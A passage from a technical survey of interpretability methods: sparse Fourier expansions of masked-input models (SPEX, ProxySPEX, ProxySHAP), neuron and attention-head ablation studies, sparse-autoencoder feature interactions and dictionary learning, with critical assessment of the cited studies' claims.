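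The rate also rises with the number of single words on the list. The only subset of a single word is the constant, so a list of the constant and 99 single words scores 100% even though it contains no interactions. Butler and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which requires every subset of an interaction to be on the list. The rate on this measure stayed high but fell as the list grew.

Part of the hierarchy may come from the choice of basis. An AND of three words has a perfect direct subset rate in the parity basis, but in the AND basis it is a single term with no smaller interactions. We would therefore expect a high rate in the parity basis from a model that is sparse in the AND basis, even if it does not combine words step by step.

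### Boosted trees as a stand-in for the model

ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy by fitting decision trees to the readings. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of questions about whether particular words are present. Gradient boosting adds up many such trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and run the language model on each.
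2. Fit boosted trees to the readings, and choose their number, depth and learning rate by cross-validation.
3. Calculate the exact parity coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients to the readings by regression if cross-validation shows an improvement.

The third step needs no further probes because a tree has a simple parity expansion. If its first question is about word $i$, the tree equals

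$$\frac{1+x_i}{2}\,t_{\text{kept}}(x) + \frac{1-x_i}{2}\,t_{\text{masked}}(x),$$

where the two smaller trees handle the cases in which the word is kept or masked. To expand the whole tree, we expand the smaller trees and combine them. Half the sum of their coefficients for a subset $S$ gives the new coefficient for $S$, and half the difference gives the one for $S$ with $i$ added.

A tree for the two-input AND first tests x₁ and predicts 0 if it is masked. Otherwise it tests x₂, and this subtree equals ½ + ½x₂. Combining the two branches gives coefficients of ¼ for the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, as in the calculation by hand. A tree of depth $d$ has at most on the order of $4^d$ coefficients, and an ensemble's coefficients are the sums of its trees' coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

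Trees suit hierarchical functions because they are grown greedily, with each step splitting on the variable that reduces the error most. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, splitting on x₁ reduces the error immediately. When x₁ is +1, x₂ has an effect of its own, and when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, x₃ does too.

When the function is a single product of five variables, a tree's first split doesn't help, because fixing any one variable leaves the average output at zero. The second, third and fourth splits don't help either, so a tree can benefit from the fifth variable only if it happens to split on the other four in a row. Butler and colleagues confirmed this difficulty with an artificial function made of ten random five-way terms, on which boosted trees did poorly. When the function also included all the subsets of such terms, boosted trees did much better than the lasso, random forests and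 small neural networks.

SPEX assumes that the target function has few large coefficients, each involving few words. ProxySPEX also assumes that large interactions come with detectable interactions among subsets of the same words. Because fewer functions meet this stronger condition, ProxySPEX can work with fewer probes. SPEX could find an isolated five-way term if the signs were clear enough, whereas ProxySPEX would probably miss it. The R² on held-out masks would then be low, but it wouldn't identify the missing term.

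### What ProxySPEX achieves at different budgets

Butler and colleagues compared the methods using $\alpha\, n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ inputs, with α equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8. For 100 inputs, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks. They used film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 image patches and words. They ran the photographs and captions through CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. For the two question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

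On 1,000 test masks per input, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than the lasso on single words, and the gap grew with the budget. The lasso levelled off because more masks can't make up for its lack of interaction terms. SPEX became competitive with the lasso only at the larger budgets. In removal tests at the largest budget, ProxySPEX found more influential features than the lasso on every task, while SPEX did so only on the film reviews.

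ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many probes as SPEX to match its faithfulness on the film reviews and photographs. It was only about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. If the required number of probes grows as $n\log n$, the advantage will also shrink on long inputs. At 1,000 words, ProxySPEX with α = 8 would use about 80,000 probes, compared with SPEX's 43,008. Butler and colleagues chose this growth rate as a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, so ProxySPEX may need fewer probes than this.

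A separate problem is that the coefficients belong to the trees. Even a perfect extraction describes the language model only as well as the trees do. Thies and colleagues try to correct this in ProxySHAP. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions are linear in the target function, so for any such index φ,

$$\phi(f) = \phi(\hat f) + \phi(f-\hat f),$$

where $\hat f$ is the tree ensemble. ProxySHAP calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second from the differences between the readings and the trees' predictions.

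But the correction adds noise. For Shapley interactions of degree $k$ among $n$ inputs, the bound on its variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of probes. With 100 words, the number of probes should be well above 100 for pairs and well above 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 inputs, it took about ten times as long and didn't improve the estimates. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, but estimates for language and image models could be checked against exact values from enumeration only up to 25 inputs.

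### SHAP values from a sparse expansion

A researcher who has recovered a few hundred parity coefficients can calculate SHAP values without further probes. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, derive a closed formula for the SHAP values of a single parity function. When masking is the only change to the input, it becomes

$$\phi_i = 2\sum_{\substack{S\ni i\\ |S|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{\hat f(S)}{|S|}.$$

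This follows from restoring the words in random order and tracking one parity function on $k$ words. Each time one of its words returns, the function changes by +2 or −2. The changes alternate in sign, and the last is always +2. A given word is equally likely to take any of the $k$ positions in the order, so its average change is $2/k$ if $k$ is odd, because there is one more +2 than −2, and zero if $k$ is even, because the changes cancel.

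For "never fails", the formula gives 2 × ¼ = ½ for each word, as before. The interaction coefficient of ¾ is by far the largest, but it contributes nothing to either SHAP value because it involves an even number of words. With 200 coefficients, each SHAP value takes at most 200 additions, whereas the definition sums over $2^{n-1}$ subsets.

Gorji and colleagues apply the idea to tabular models rather than to the masks of one text. They expand the whole model once and reuse the expansion for every input they want to explain. They fill in missing features with values from background examples in the data. For each background example, the same argument applies to the features in $S$ on which that example differs from the input. The expansion is exact for trees but approximate for neural networks. They justify the approximation with evidence that fully connected networks favour low-degree functions.

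*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) bounds how much SHAP values can change when a researcher drops coefficients, in terms of the root-mean-square size of what was dropped. Even with this bound, high faithfulness doesn't guarantee accurate SHAP values, because SHAP gives the complete text far more weight than random masks do. Suppose the target function includes a bonus of 1 that applies only when all 30 words of a prompt are present. SHAP gives each word 1/30 of this bonus. Like the thirty-variable AND neuron, the bonus has parity coefficients far too small to recover. If the rest of the target function has variance 1, leaving the bonus out lowers R² by about one part in a billion.

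The omitted function has a root-mean-square size of about 1/33,000, yet it changes every SHAP value by 1/30. Any such bound for uniformly random masks must therefore allow for an error about 1,100 times the size of the omitted function, and this factor grows rapidly with the length of the text. Two probes are enough to catch this particular failure. SHAP values must add up to the output on the complete text minus the output with everything masked, so the researcher can measure both outputs and compare their difference with the sum of the surrogate's SHAP values.

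## Testing combinations of neurons and attention heads

Researchers can also switch a network's internal units on and off instead of the words in its prompt. Each unit becomes an on/off variable, and the target function is the resulting output of the rest of the network, such as a logit. Researchers have tried this with neurons, attention heads and the features of sparse autoencoders. They disagree about whether the effects of separate units add up, which would make interaction terms unnecessary.

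### Searching the patterns that occur in the data

Reing and colleagues' method, Activation Spectroscopy (ActSpec), records each neuron in a layer as on or off and looks for large parity coefficients of an output logit. The method sets the target function to zero on unobserved patterns, which can create apparent interactions, so they add a filter to the Goldreich–Levin search. The filter keeps a neuron out of a subset as redundant if its state nearly always equals some product of the states already in the subset.

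On the four observed patterns in the five-neuron example, x₃, x₄, the product x₁x₂ and the output are always equal, and x₅ is always on. Eight of the 32 parity functions therefore match the output perfectly. The filter removes five of them and leaves {x₃}, {x₄} and {x₁, x₂}. These three are equal on every observed pattern, so the data can't determine which one the network uses. To find out, a researcher would have to change x₃ without changing x₄, which creates a pattern outside the data.

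### A function with a known answer

For their first test, Reing and colleagues used a function of four ±1 variables. It equals +1 if x₃ and x₄ are both +1, or if the four values are in ascending or descending order, and −1 otherwise. All 16 parity coefficients are non-zero. The largest is 5/8, for x₃x₄. Three other pairs have coefficients of size 3/8, and the remaining twelve coefficients have size 1/8.

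They compared ActSpec with eight attribution methods that give each variable a single score. To make the results comparable, they converted coefficients into influences. A variable's influence is the share of inputs on which flipping it changes the output, and it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all subsets that contain the variable. They measured error as the total variation distance from the true influences:

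| Setting | ActSpec | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, hand-built network | 0 | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| Four variables, trained network | 0 | 0.031 | 0.105 |
| One constant variable added | 0 | 0.166 | 0.475 |
| 96 noise variables added, 1,000 samples per estimate | 0.042 | 0.246 | 0.696 |
| 96 noise variables added, 50 samples per estimate | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

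With 50 samples, only the largest coefficients, such as the one for x₃x₄, appeared consistently. Two methods based on Shapley values didn't finish in a reasonable time with 100 variables.

The comparison favours ActSpec because influence is a sum of the coefficients that ActSpec looks for, while the other methods estimate different quantities. Reing and colleagues say that the four largest coefficients were enough for a perfect estimate, but those four alone don't explain the zeros. They give x₁ and x₂ 17.3% of the total influence each, while the true share is 18.75%. An exact match also needs the twelve small coefficients, which add the same amount to every variable.

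The results do show that the search can pick out a few interactions among 100 variables. But the noise variables are random, so all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are valid inputs and the search can test any of them, which isn't true of a real layer.

### Why the sampling guarantee doesn't carry over

Reing and colleagues claim that Goldreich–Levin's guarantees still hold when the samples come only from observed patterns. They argue that all other patterns contribute zero, so averaging over the observed patterns gives the right answer up to a constant factor. The argument is correct for a single coefficient chosen in advance.

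However, the search estimates single coefficients only in its last stage. Before that, it estimates the weight of whole groups, using pairs of patterns that agree on every neuron it hasn't reached yet. Natural data rarely contains such pairs. If no two observed patterns agree on all of those neurons, each pattern can pair only with itself. The product of the two readings is then $f(x)^2$ for every subset, because the parity factor appears twice and cancels, so every group gets the same estimated weight.

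More samples don't help, because a function that is zero outside the data really does have equal weights. The search therefore has no basis for choosing one group over another. If it keeps every group, the number of groups doubles at each split, reaching about a million after 20 splits.

If 60,000 images each produce a different pattern in a layer of 100 neurons, there are 1.8 billion pairs of images. If the neurons were independent and each were on half of the time, on average fewer than two pairs would agree on any given 30 neurons. The weights would stay almost equal until the search had worked through about 70 neurons, leaving about 30. Neurons in a trained network are correlated and many are usually off, so more pairs agree, but not necessarily enough in the early stages.

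The constant factor also makes the coefficients very small. With 60,000 patterns out of 2¹⁰⁰, a parity function that matches the output perfectly on the data has a coefficient of only about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ over the full set. Rescaling the coefficients so that a perfect match counts as 1 fixes this, but Parseval's identity then no longer limits the number of large coefficients. The five-neuron example has eight coefficients of size 1, whereas a function on the full set can have only one. The redundancy filter has to remove the extra ones, and the original guarantee doesn't cover how well it does so.

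A researcher could create the missing pairs and restore the guarantee by setting the neurons by hand and running the rest of the network, but this would bring back the unrealistic patterns that Reing and colleagues wanted to avoid. This problem doesn't arise when every pattern is a valid input. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applies Goldreich–Levin to TurboAE, a neural network that encodes binary messages, and queries the network directly. The search looks for the largest coefficient by lowering the threshold until it finds a subset that stays the same from run to run.

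### What on/off states leave out

Recording neurons as on or off treats activations of 0.1 and 5 as the same. Reing and colleagues found that in all their experiments each joint on/off pattern came from only one vector of activations, though they aren't sure how generally this holds. With many neurons it is almost certain to hold, because a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ possible patterns and 60,000 images will seldom share one.

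A unique pattern of on/off states identifies the image, but the output may not depend on those states in a simple way. Suppose the output depends only on whether one neuron's activation exceeds 2, and that this neuron is always above zero. Its on/off state never changes, so its coefficient can't help predict the output. The other neurons' states still identify each image, so an expansion in those states can reproduce every output in the data. It would do so through large interactions among neurons that have no effect on the output, using them like a lookup table.

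Some networks also have no natural "off" value for a neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for negative input, but RoBERTa, the language model in the last of these experiments, uses a smooth function that outputs small negative numbers instead, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

### Digits and sentiment

Reing and colleagues next ran ActSpec on a small network that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. With black-and-white pixels as variables, the search picked out the inner bar for telling 0 from 8 and the top bar for telling 7 from 1. For classifying all ten digits, it picked out their outlines. The scores from two gradient-based methods hardly changed between these tasks.

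They then looked at a hidden layer in networks trained with different amounts of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. With more dropout, the subsets became smaller and more neurons were redundant. They suggest that networks trained with more dropout store the relevant information in fewer neurons and keep spare copies of it. But the two trends aren't independent evidence, because the filter leaves redundant neurons out of the subsets, so more redundancy could by itself make the subsets smaller.

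The largest experiment used layer 10 of a RoBERTa model trained to recognise emotions in text. The search returned sets of up to four neurons. Reing and colleagues then intervened on 6,400 sentences, setting each neuron in a set to zero if it was active and to its mean activation if it wasn't. For 32.4% of the sentences, changing at least one of the sets altered the classification. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for random sets of the same sizes. Trying several sets on each sentence also raises the chance that one of them changes the classification.

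In 0.96% of cases, changing a group and changing its individual neurons led to different decisions. For one sentence about a horror film podcast, changing neuron 700 alone altered the predicted emotion, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. Reing and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that the neurons' joint state matters. However, additive effects can produce the same result. Suppose the decision flips when a score falls by 0.5. If changing neuron 700 lowers the score by 1 and changing the other two raises it by 0.8, changing all three lowers it by only 0.2, so the decision stays the same. Comparing the logits instead of the decisions would distinguish additive effects from interactions.

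### Finding important attention heads with few masks

An attention head is easier to treat as a switch, because a researcher can set its output to zero and let the rest of the network run. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that a model needs for a particular task. They assume that only a few heads matter and that the effects of removing them roughly add up. Their method has three steps:

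1. Draw masks that each switch off 1% to 5% of all heads. The masks are stratified, meaning that every head is off in about the same number of them.
2. Run the model with each mask on a sample of questions, usually 100, and record its accuracy.
3. Fit a lasso with one coefficient per head, and select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

One evaluation is therefore a whole set of questions answered under one mask, which takes many forward passes.

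The tests covered three Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads. Switching off the five selected heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 23 to 61 percentage points, and on MBPP, a set of programming problems, by 7 to 49 points. The number of swear words that the models produced on request fell by 22% to 80%, and their rhyming scores fell by 17 to 33 points. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 41 for the selected heads.

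For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, Bair and colleagues also compared the lasso with two exhaustive searches. The one-shot search tests every head once and takes the five worst losses. The greedy search removes the most important head, tests all the others again, and repeats this until it has removed five:

| Task | Greedy, 5,120 evaluations | One-shot, 1,024 evaluations | Stratified masks and lasso |
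|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −55.4 | −47.9 | −48.4 (100 evaluations) |
| MBPP | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 (100) |

The lasso came close to the greedy search on three of the four tasks while using a small fraction of the evaluations. The GSM8K figure is from a favourable run, since the average over three random seeds was 40.6 points.

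The evaluation counts leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at three ablation rates each, and keeping the combination whose selected heads reduce performance the most when ablated. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing each head once. The method saves evaluations only if the same settings work for a new task. For GSM8K, the best settings on all six models used 100 or 200 masks, but the ablation rate varied from 1% to 5%.

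### How much 100 masks can identify

In the GSM8K experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 100 masks switched off about 20 heads, so each head was off in only two masks. If each mask had switched off half as many, every head would have been off exactly once. The ten heads in a mask would then always have been off together, and no regression could have separated their effects.

The compressed-sensing guarantee, which requires $\mu^2 s \log N$ measurements up to a constant, doesn't explain why so few masks are enough. A variable that is off 2% of the time, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has magnitude 7 when it is off, so $\mu^2$ is about 49. For five important heads out of 1,024, the formula gives about 1,700 measurements before multiplying by the unknown constant. Switching off half of the heads would reduce $\mu$ to 1 and the number of measurements to 35, but Bair and colleagues found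 that masks with many missing heads damage the whole model and hide the contributions of single heads.

The identified heads are also not very stable. If the one-shot search is treated as correct, searches with 100 masks found on average half of its top two heads and a third of its top five. With 300 masks, these shares rose to two thirds and about half. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads matter much for GSM8K, so the others are close to interchangeable. Removing those two lowers accuracy by 35 points.

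Earlier research on arithmetic in the same model independently supports the lasso's selection of those two heads. It found that one attends to the first number in an expression and the other to the second, so in this case the lasso selected units with an understandable role.

It is less certain that the selected heads correspond to capabilities. In the two smallest Llama models, a single head supports both general-knowledge questions and questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing it reduces accuracy on both to near chance but leaves other language tasks intact. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head handles the multiple-choice format. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the model can no longer answer in the required form. They excluded from the task lists a few "universal" heads, found in the first two layers of most models, whose removal causes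 repetitive or meaningless text. The selected heads also aren't sufficient for the tasks, since a model that kept only those heads performed poorly.

Other researchers have used the same regression but made more cautious claims. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a study of models that exchange internal states, ranks 1,152 attention heads using 200 masks that each switch off about 5% of them. It describes the additive surrogate as a heuristic for ranking and doesn't assume that heads act independently.

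### Interactions between heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, which fits boosted trees and extracts their parity coefficients, to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wanted to remove as many heads as possible without losing accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They worked with the 96 heads in three layers at a time, either the first three, three in the middle or the last three.

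For each layer group, they drew 5,000 random subsets with about half of the heads switched off and measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions. At 1.7 seconds per subset, this took about two and a half hours on one processor. They fitted both ProxySPEX and a lasso without interactions, and used each surrogate to choose the best set of heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the model was more accurate with the heads chosen using ProxySPEX than with those chosen using the lasso, in every layer group and at every level of pruning. The ProxySPEX sets also did better than the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size.

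Accuracy on 111 questions has a standard error of about four points, so small differences in any one comparison mean little. The consistent direction of the differences is more informative, although all the comparisons use the same test questions.

Butler and colleagues also found that interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the weight in the last layers than in the first. A small part of this difference may come from their procedure. After switching off some heads in a layer, they compensated by dividing the layer's output by the fraction of heads still on, so the effect of one head depends on how many others in its layer are on. If everything after the heads were linear, this rescaling would still create interactions within a layer, with about 3% as much weight as the single-head terms. That is too little to explain a marked increase, and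 they rescaled the early layers in the same way.

### A direct comparison of the two methods

Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on finding mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the five heads that each method selected and measured the change in accuracy:

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
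| Stratified masks and lasso | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| Stratified masks and lasso | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for this purpose, since the lasso did as well with fewer evaluations and searched over ten times as many heads. But they developed one of the methods being compared, and, citing limited computing resources, they gave ProxySPEX 500 evaluations, whereas Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 for three layers.

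Restricting ProxySPEX to layers 14 to 16 made it easier to find the two heads that account for most of the loss, since both are in those layers, but it ruled out any important heads elsewhere. The lasso's results also vary a lot. In another experiment by Bair and colleagues, 300 evaluations on the same model gave an average loss of 52.4 points on GSM8K, 11 more than in this comparison. Since results can differ that much between sets of runs, −41.1 and −41.9 may be close by coincidence.

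The test also suits an additive method. The goal is to find five heads that do damage when removed together, and a head that does damage when removed alone is usually a good choice. Butler and colleagues asked which heads a model can lose without harm. That depends partly on whether two heads can replace each other.

### Heads that replace each other

Suppose two heads do the same job, and accuracy falls by 40 points only when both are off. If each mask switches off 2% of the heads, switching off one head matters only in the 2% of cases where the other is also off. Its average effect is 0.8 points, and the lasso will miss both heads. If each mask switches off half the heads, the average effect of each head is 20 points, and the lasso will detect both even without an interaction term.

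Masks that switch off few heads can't reveal such interactions. If each mask switches off 2% of heads, the chance that at least one of 100 masks switches off both heads in a given pair is about 4%. The lasso's success therefore shows that some heads matter individually, but it isn't evidence that interactions are rare.

Bair and colleagues' results show signs of interactions. If effects simply added up, the greedy and one-shot searches would choose the same five heads, but the greedy choice did much more damage on rhyming and swearing. Random variation may explain part of the gap, particularly for swearing, where the searches used only six prompts. The losses on GSM8K also suggest interactions. As Bair and colleagues removed the lasso's five heads one after another, the total loss rose from 28.1 to 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4 points. The fifth head added almost 9 points, more than the second,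 third or fourth, though it would have added the least if effects were additive and the ranking were correct. Either the ranking was wrong or the later heads had been compensating for earlier ones.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives stronger evidence that several heads can perform one function together. It examines induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Switching off the five clearest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of that benefit, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, switching off a connected community of 443 heads removed 97.1%, while switching off an equally large set of other heads removed only 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, however, switching off an equally large random set removed 63.5%, so a large loss is weak evidence on its own, without such a control.

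The number of heads switched off thus determines which function is studied. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes to the other extreme and switches off 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 random masks per sample. It fits an additive model to a rescaled logit and measures R² on held-out masks. Most of the masks switch off both heads in any given redundant pair, which reveals their contributions but takes the model far from its normal state.

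### Combinations of sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often test the features of a sparse autoencoder, another kind of internal unit, by removing one chosen set. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares selected features with random ones of similar frequency and strength. In one task, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random ones left it at 93.6% on average. This shows that the set matters as a whole, but testing a single set can't show whether the combined effect equals the sum of the features' individual effects.

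Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different subsets of the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position for each prompt. They subtracted the contributions of the chosen features from the activation vector and left the rest unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They then measured a logit or a difference between two logits. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets for each prompt, using 256 to fit a surrogate and 128 to test it.

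One surrogate was additive, fitted with only single features, and another also included all 120 pairs. The tests covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and six behaviours, such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts. For the median prompt, the additive surrogate left between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variance unexplained, depending on the model and behaviour. Adding pairs improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, but there was little room for improvement. The average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

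Ma and colleagues replaced the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples, which gives the same number of coefficients. The pairs did better in every combination, so they weren't useful merely because they made the surrogate more flexible. However, a surrogate with 137 coefficients needs enough probes. When it was fitted on 160 subsets instead of 256, the pairs improved the ranking in only nine of the 18 combinations.

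Ma and colleagues also tested whether the choice of features matters. For each prompt, they replaced the 16 contributions with rotated versions that span the same space and have the same sum. The activation vector is therefore the same when all 16 are on, but each switch controls a different vector. The additive surrogate fitted the autoencoder's features better than the rotated ones in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral-7B, the unexplained share for subject–verb agreement was 2.2% with the original features and 12% with the rotated ones. For a number-comparison task, the shares were 6.5% and 6.6%. Whether effects add up therefore depends partly on which directions in the activation space the researcher switches.

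The additive surrogate's fit also depends on how much of the network comes after the switches. At the earliest layers tested, the surrogate left 11% to 32% of the variance unexplained, and the share was usually lower at later layers. The rotated directions showed the same decline, so much of it probably comes from having less computation left after the switches. The additive fit also improved in eight of nine cases when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution. This is expected of a smooth function, which is nearly linear over short distances, and it suggests another reason why masks that remove 2% of the heads favour an additive method.

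The additive surrogate worked much less well for steering, in which researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published features for Llama-3.1-8B, spread over layers 12 to 30, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark for 1,024 combinations of these features. The additive surrogate had an R² of only 36% on combinations not used to fit it. Including pairs of features raised the R² to 61% and the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

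Adding pairwise terms had mixed results across the 14 subjects. It raised R² from 8% to 44% in chemistry but lowered it in five subjects, including law, where it fell from 23% to 7%. Each subject had only 100 questions, so its accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point. With 137 coefficients fitted to 512 combinations, the pairwise surrogate can fit noise from this small sample of questions.

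## Learning the basis from the activations

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the features of a sparse autoencoder combined more additively than rotated directions spanning the same space, so it matters which directions a researcher switches on and off. The autoencoder learned these features from recorded activations, which suggests that researchers might learn a basis instead of guessing it.

But this is a basis for something else. A dictionary describes one activation vector at a time, not one unit across many inputs. If we leave out the constant offset, its weighted sum of directions is

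$$h = Wz.$$

Here $h$ lists the activations of $d$ neurons on one input, the columns $w_f$ of the matrix $W$ are the directions, and at most $k$ of the $F$ feature values $z_f$ are non-zero. To find out how a feature depends on combinations of words, a researcher still has to expand $z_f$ in a basis over the inputs. The dictionary offers a better choice of target functions and switches, and researchers can learn it from activations on ordinary text.

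### More features than neurons

Many researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have neurons, a phenomenon called superposition. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with five feature directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. Directions 1 and 2 are 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, projecting the activation vector onto direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because feature 2 interferes.

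The result is worse if features 1 and 3 are both active. Their directions add up to 0.62 times direction 2, so the activation vector is the same as if feature 2 alone were weakly active. Two neurons can represent these five features only if such pairs are never active together.

More neurons can prevent such coincidences. The compressed-sensing guarantees for random probes also apply with neurons as the measurements, so on the order of $k\log(F/k)$ neurons are enough to recover $z$ from $h$. Recovery uses ℓ1 minimisation, which requires knowing $W$. A researcher can write down the matrix for a chosen parity basis and set of masks, but as Levine points out, a trained network doesn't come with a list of its feature directions.

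Dictionary learning therefore has to infer both $W$ and a separate $z$ for every recorded vector. The activations alone can't determine them, because for any invertible matrix $M$, the dictionary $WM$ with feature values $M^{-1}z$ gives exactly the same activations. Requiring sparsity excludes most alternatives, since $M^{-1}z$ usually has many non-zero entries. Classical theorems show that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions. These theorems don't guarantee that a practical algorithm will find the dictionary, and the researcher also has to choose $F$.

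### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding, the older approach, minimises

$$\sum_{j}\Big(\tfrac12\,\|h^{(j)} - Wz^{(j)}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_f |z^{(j)}_f|\Big)$$

over the dictionary and all the feature values, with each direction limited to length 1. Without that limit, longer directions and smaller feature values would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It holds $W$ fixed and solves a lasso problem for each activation vector, then holds the feature values fixed and improves $W$.

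FISTA is a common solver for the lasso step. It starts with all feature values at zero, then runs a few hundred iterations, each of which adjusts the values to reduce the difference between $Wz$ and $h$ and shrinks them towards zero. In the pentagon, projection gives 1.31 for both of the active neighbours, but together these values overshoot $h$. If negative feature values are ruled out, as they are in a ReLU autoencoder, FISTA converges to about 1 for both.

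A sparse autoencoder replaces the solver with an encoder, which calculates all the feature values in one pass:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(h-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat h = Wz + b.$$

The second formula is the decoder. Training fits $E$, $W$, $b$ and $c$ together to minimise the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_f |z_f|$. Top-K autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU autoencoders set values below a learned threshold to zero.

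For 512 neurons and 2,048 features, the encoder takes about a million multiplications per activation vector, compared with hundreds of millions for 200 steps of FISTA. Neither method needs additional forward passes. But the encoder can't revise one feature's value based on another's, and training can fit it to the features that usually occur together. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

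### Combinations missing from the training data

A few million probes cover almost none of a large combinatorial input set, so a learned dictionary has to work on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations with known features. They drew a random matrix $W$, built a feature vector $z$ with $k$ random values between 0 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, and computed the activations $h = Wz$.

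Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. With 100 features and ten active at a time, there are about 2.5 billion possible test combinations, none of which occurs in training. A classifier had to predict from the recovered values whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

A linear probe can fail this test when, for example, two neurons store three features and the training inputs combine only features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. When features 1 and 2 are active, the points where feature 1 equals 0.5 lie on a line parallel to feature 2's direction, and the probe can learn that line. When features 1 and 3 are active, the correct line is parallel to feature 3's direction, so the learned line misclassifies some of the inputs. In the same setting, a sparse autoencoder with an enlarged encoder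 recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but mapped every new input to one of those combinations.

The larger experiments had up to 10,000 features. To find the source of the errors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues combined different dictionaries with different ways of calculating the feature values:

| Method | Directions | Feature values | Correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
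| Linear probe | none | linear fit to the true values | below 0.1 with 10,000 features |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned with the encoder | encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Frozen decoder | from the autoencoder | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Sparse coding | learned by alternation | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95, but 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| Oracle | true directions | FISTA | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones |

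When FISTA used the true directions, classification on new combinations was about 97% accurate at every size, so the activations contained the necessary information and FISTA could extract it. When FISTA used the autoencoder's directions, it did little better than the encoder, which suggests that the learned dictionary is the main problem. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 features per input, but only about one of them was among the ten truly active features.

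Top-K autoencoders with 100 features are an exception. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with those directions reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate experiment of the same size, the correlation for the Top-K encoder's own values levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, so the encoder seems to have been less accurate than the directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether Top-K's directions stay this accurate with thousands of features.

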